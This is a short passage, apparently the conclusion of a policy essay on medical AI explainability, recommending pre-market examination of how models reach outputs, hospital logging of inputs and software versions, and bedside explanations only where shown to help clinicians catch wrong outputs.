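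The evidence supports requiring makers to examine how their models reach their outputs before sale and to report the findings to regulators, because explanations have exposed real faults at that stage. Hospitals should also have to log the inputs and software version behind each output, so that a patient or investigator can question it later. Displaying explanations at the bedside should become mandatory only for products whose makers can show that they help clinicians reject wrong outputs without making them reject more of the right ones.
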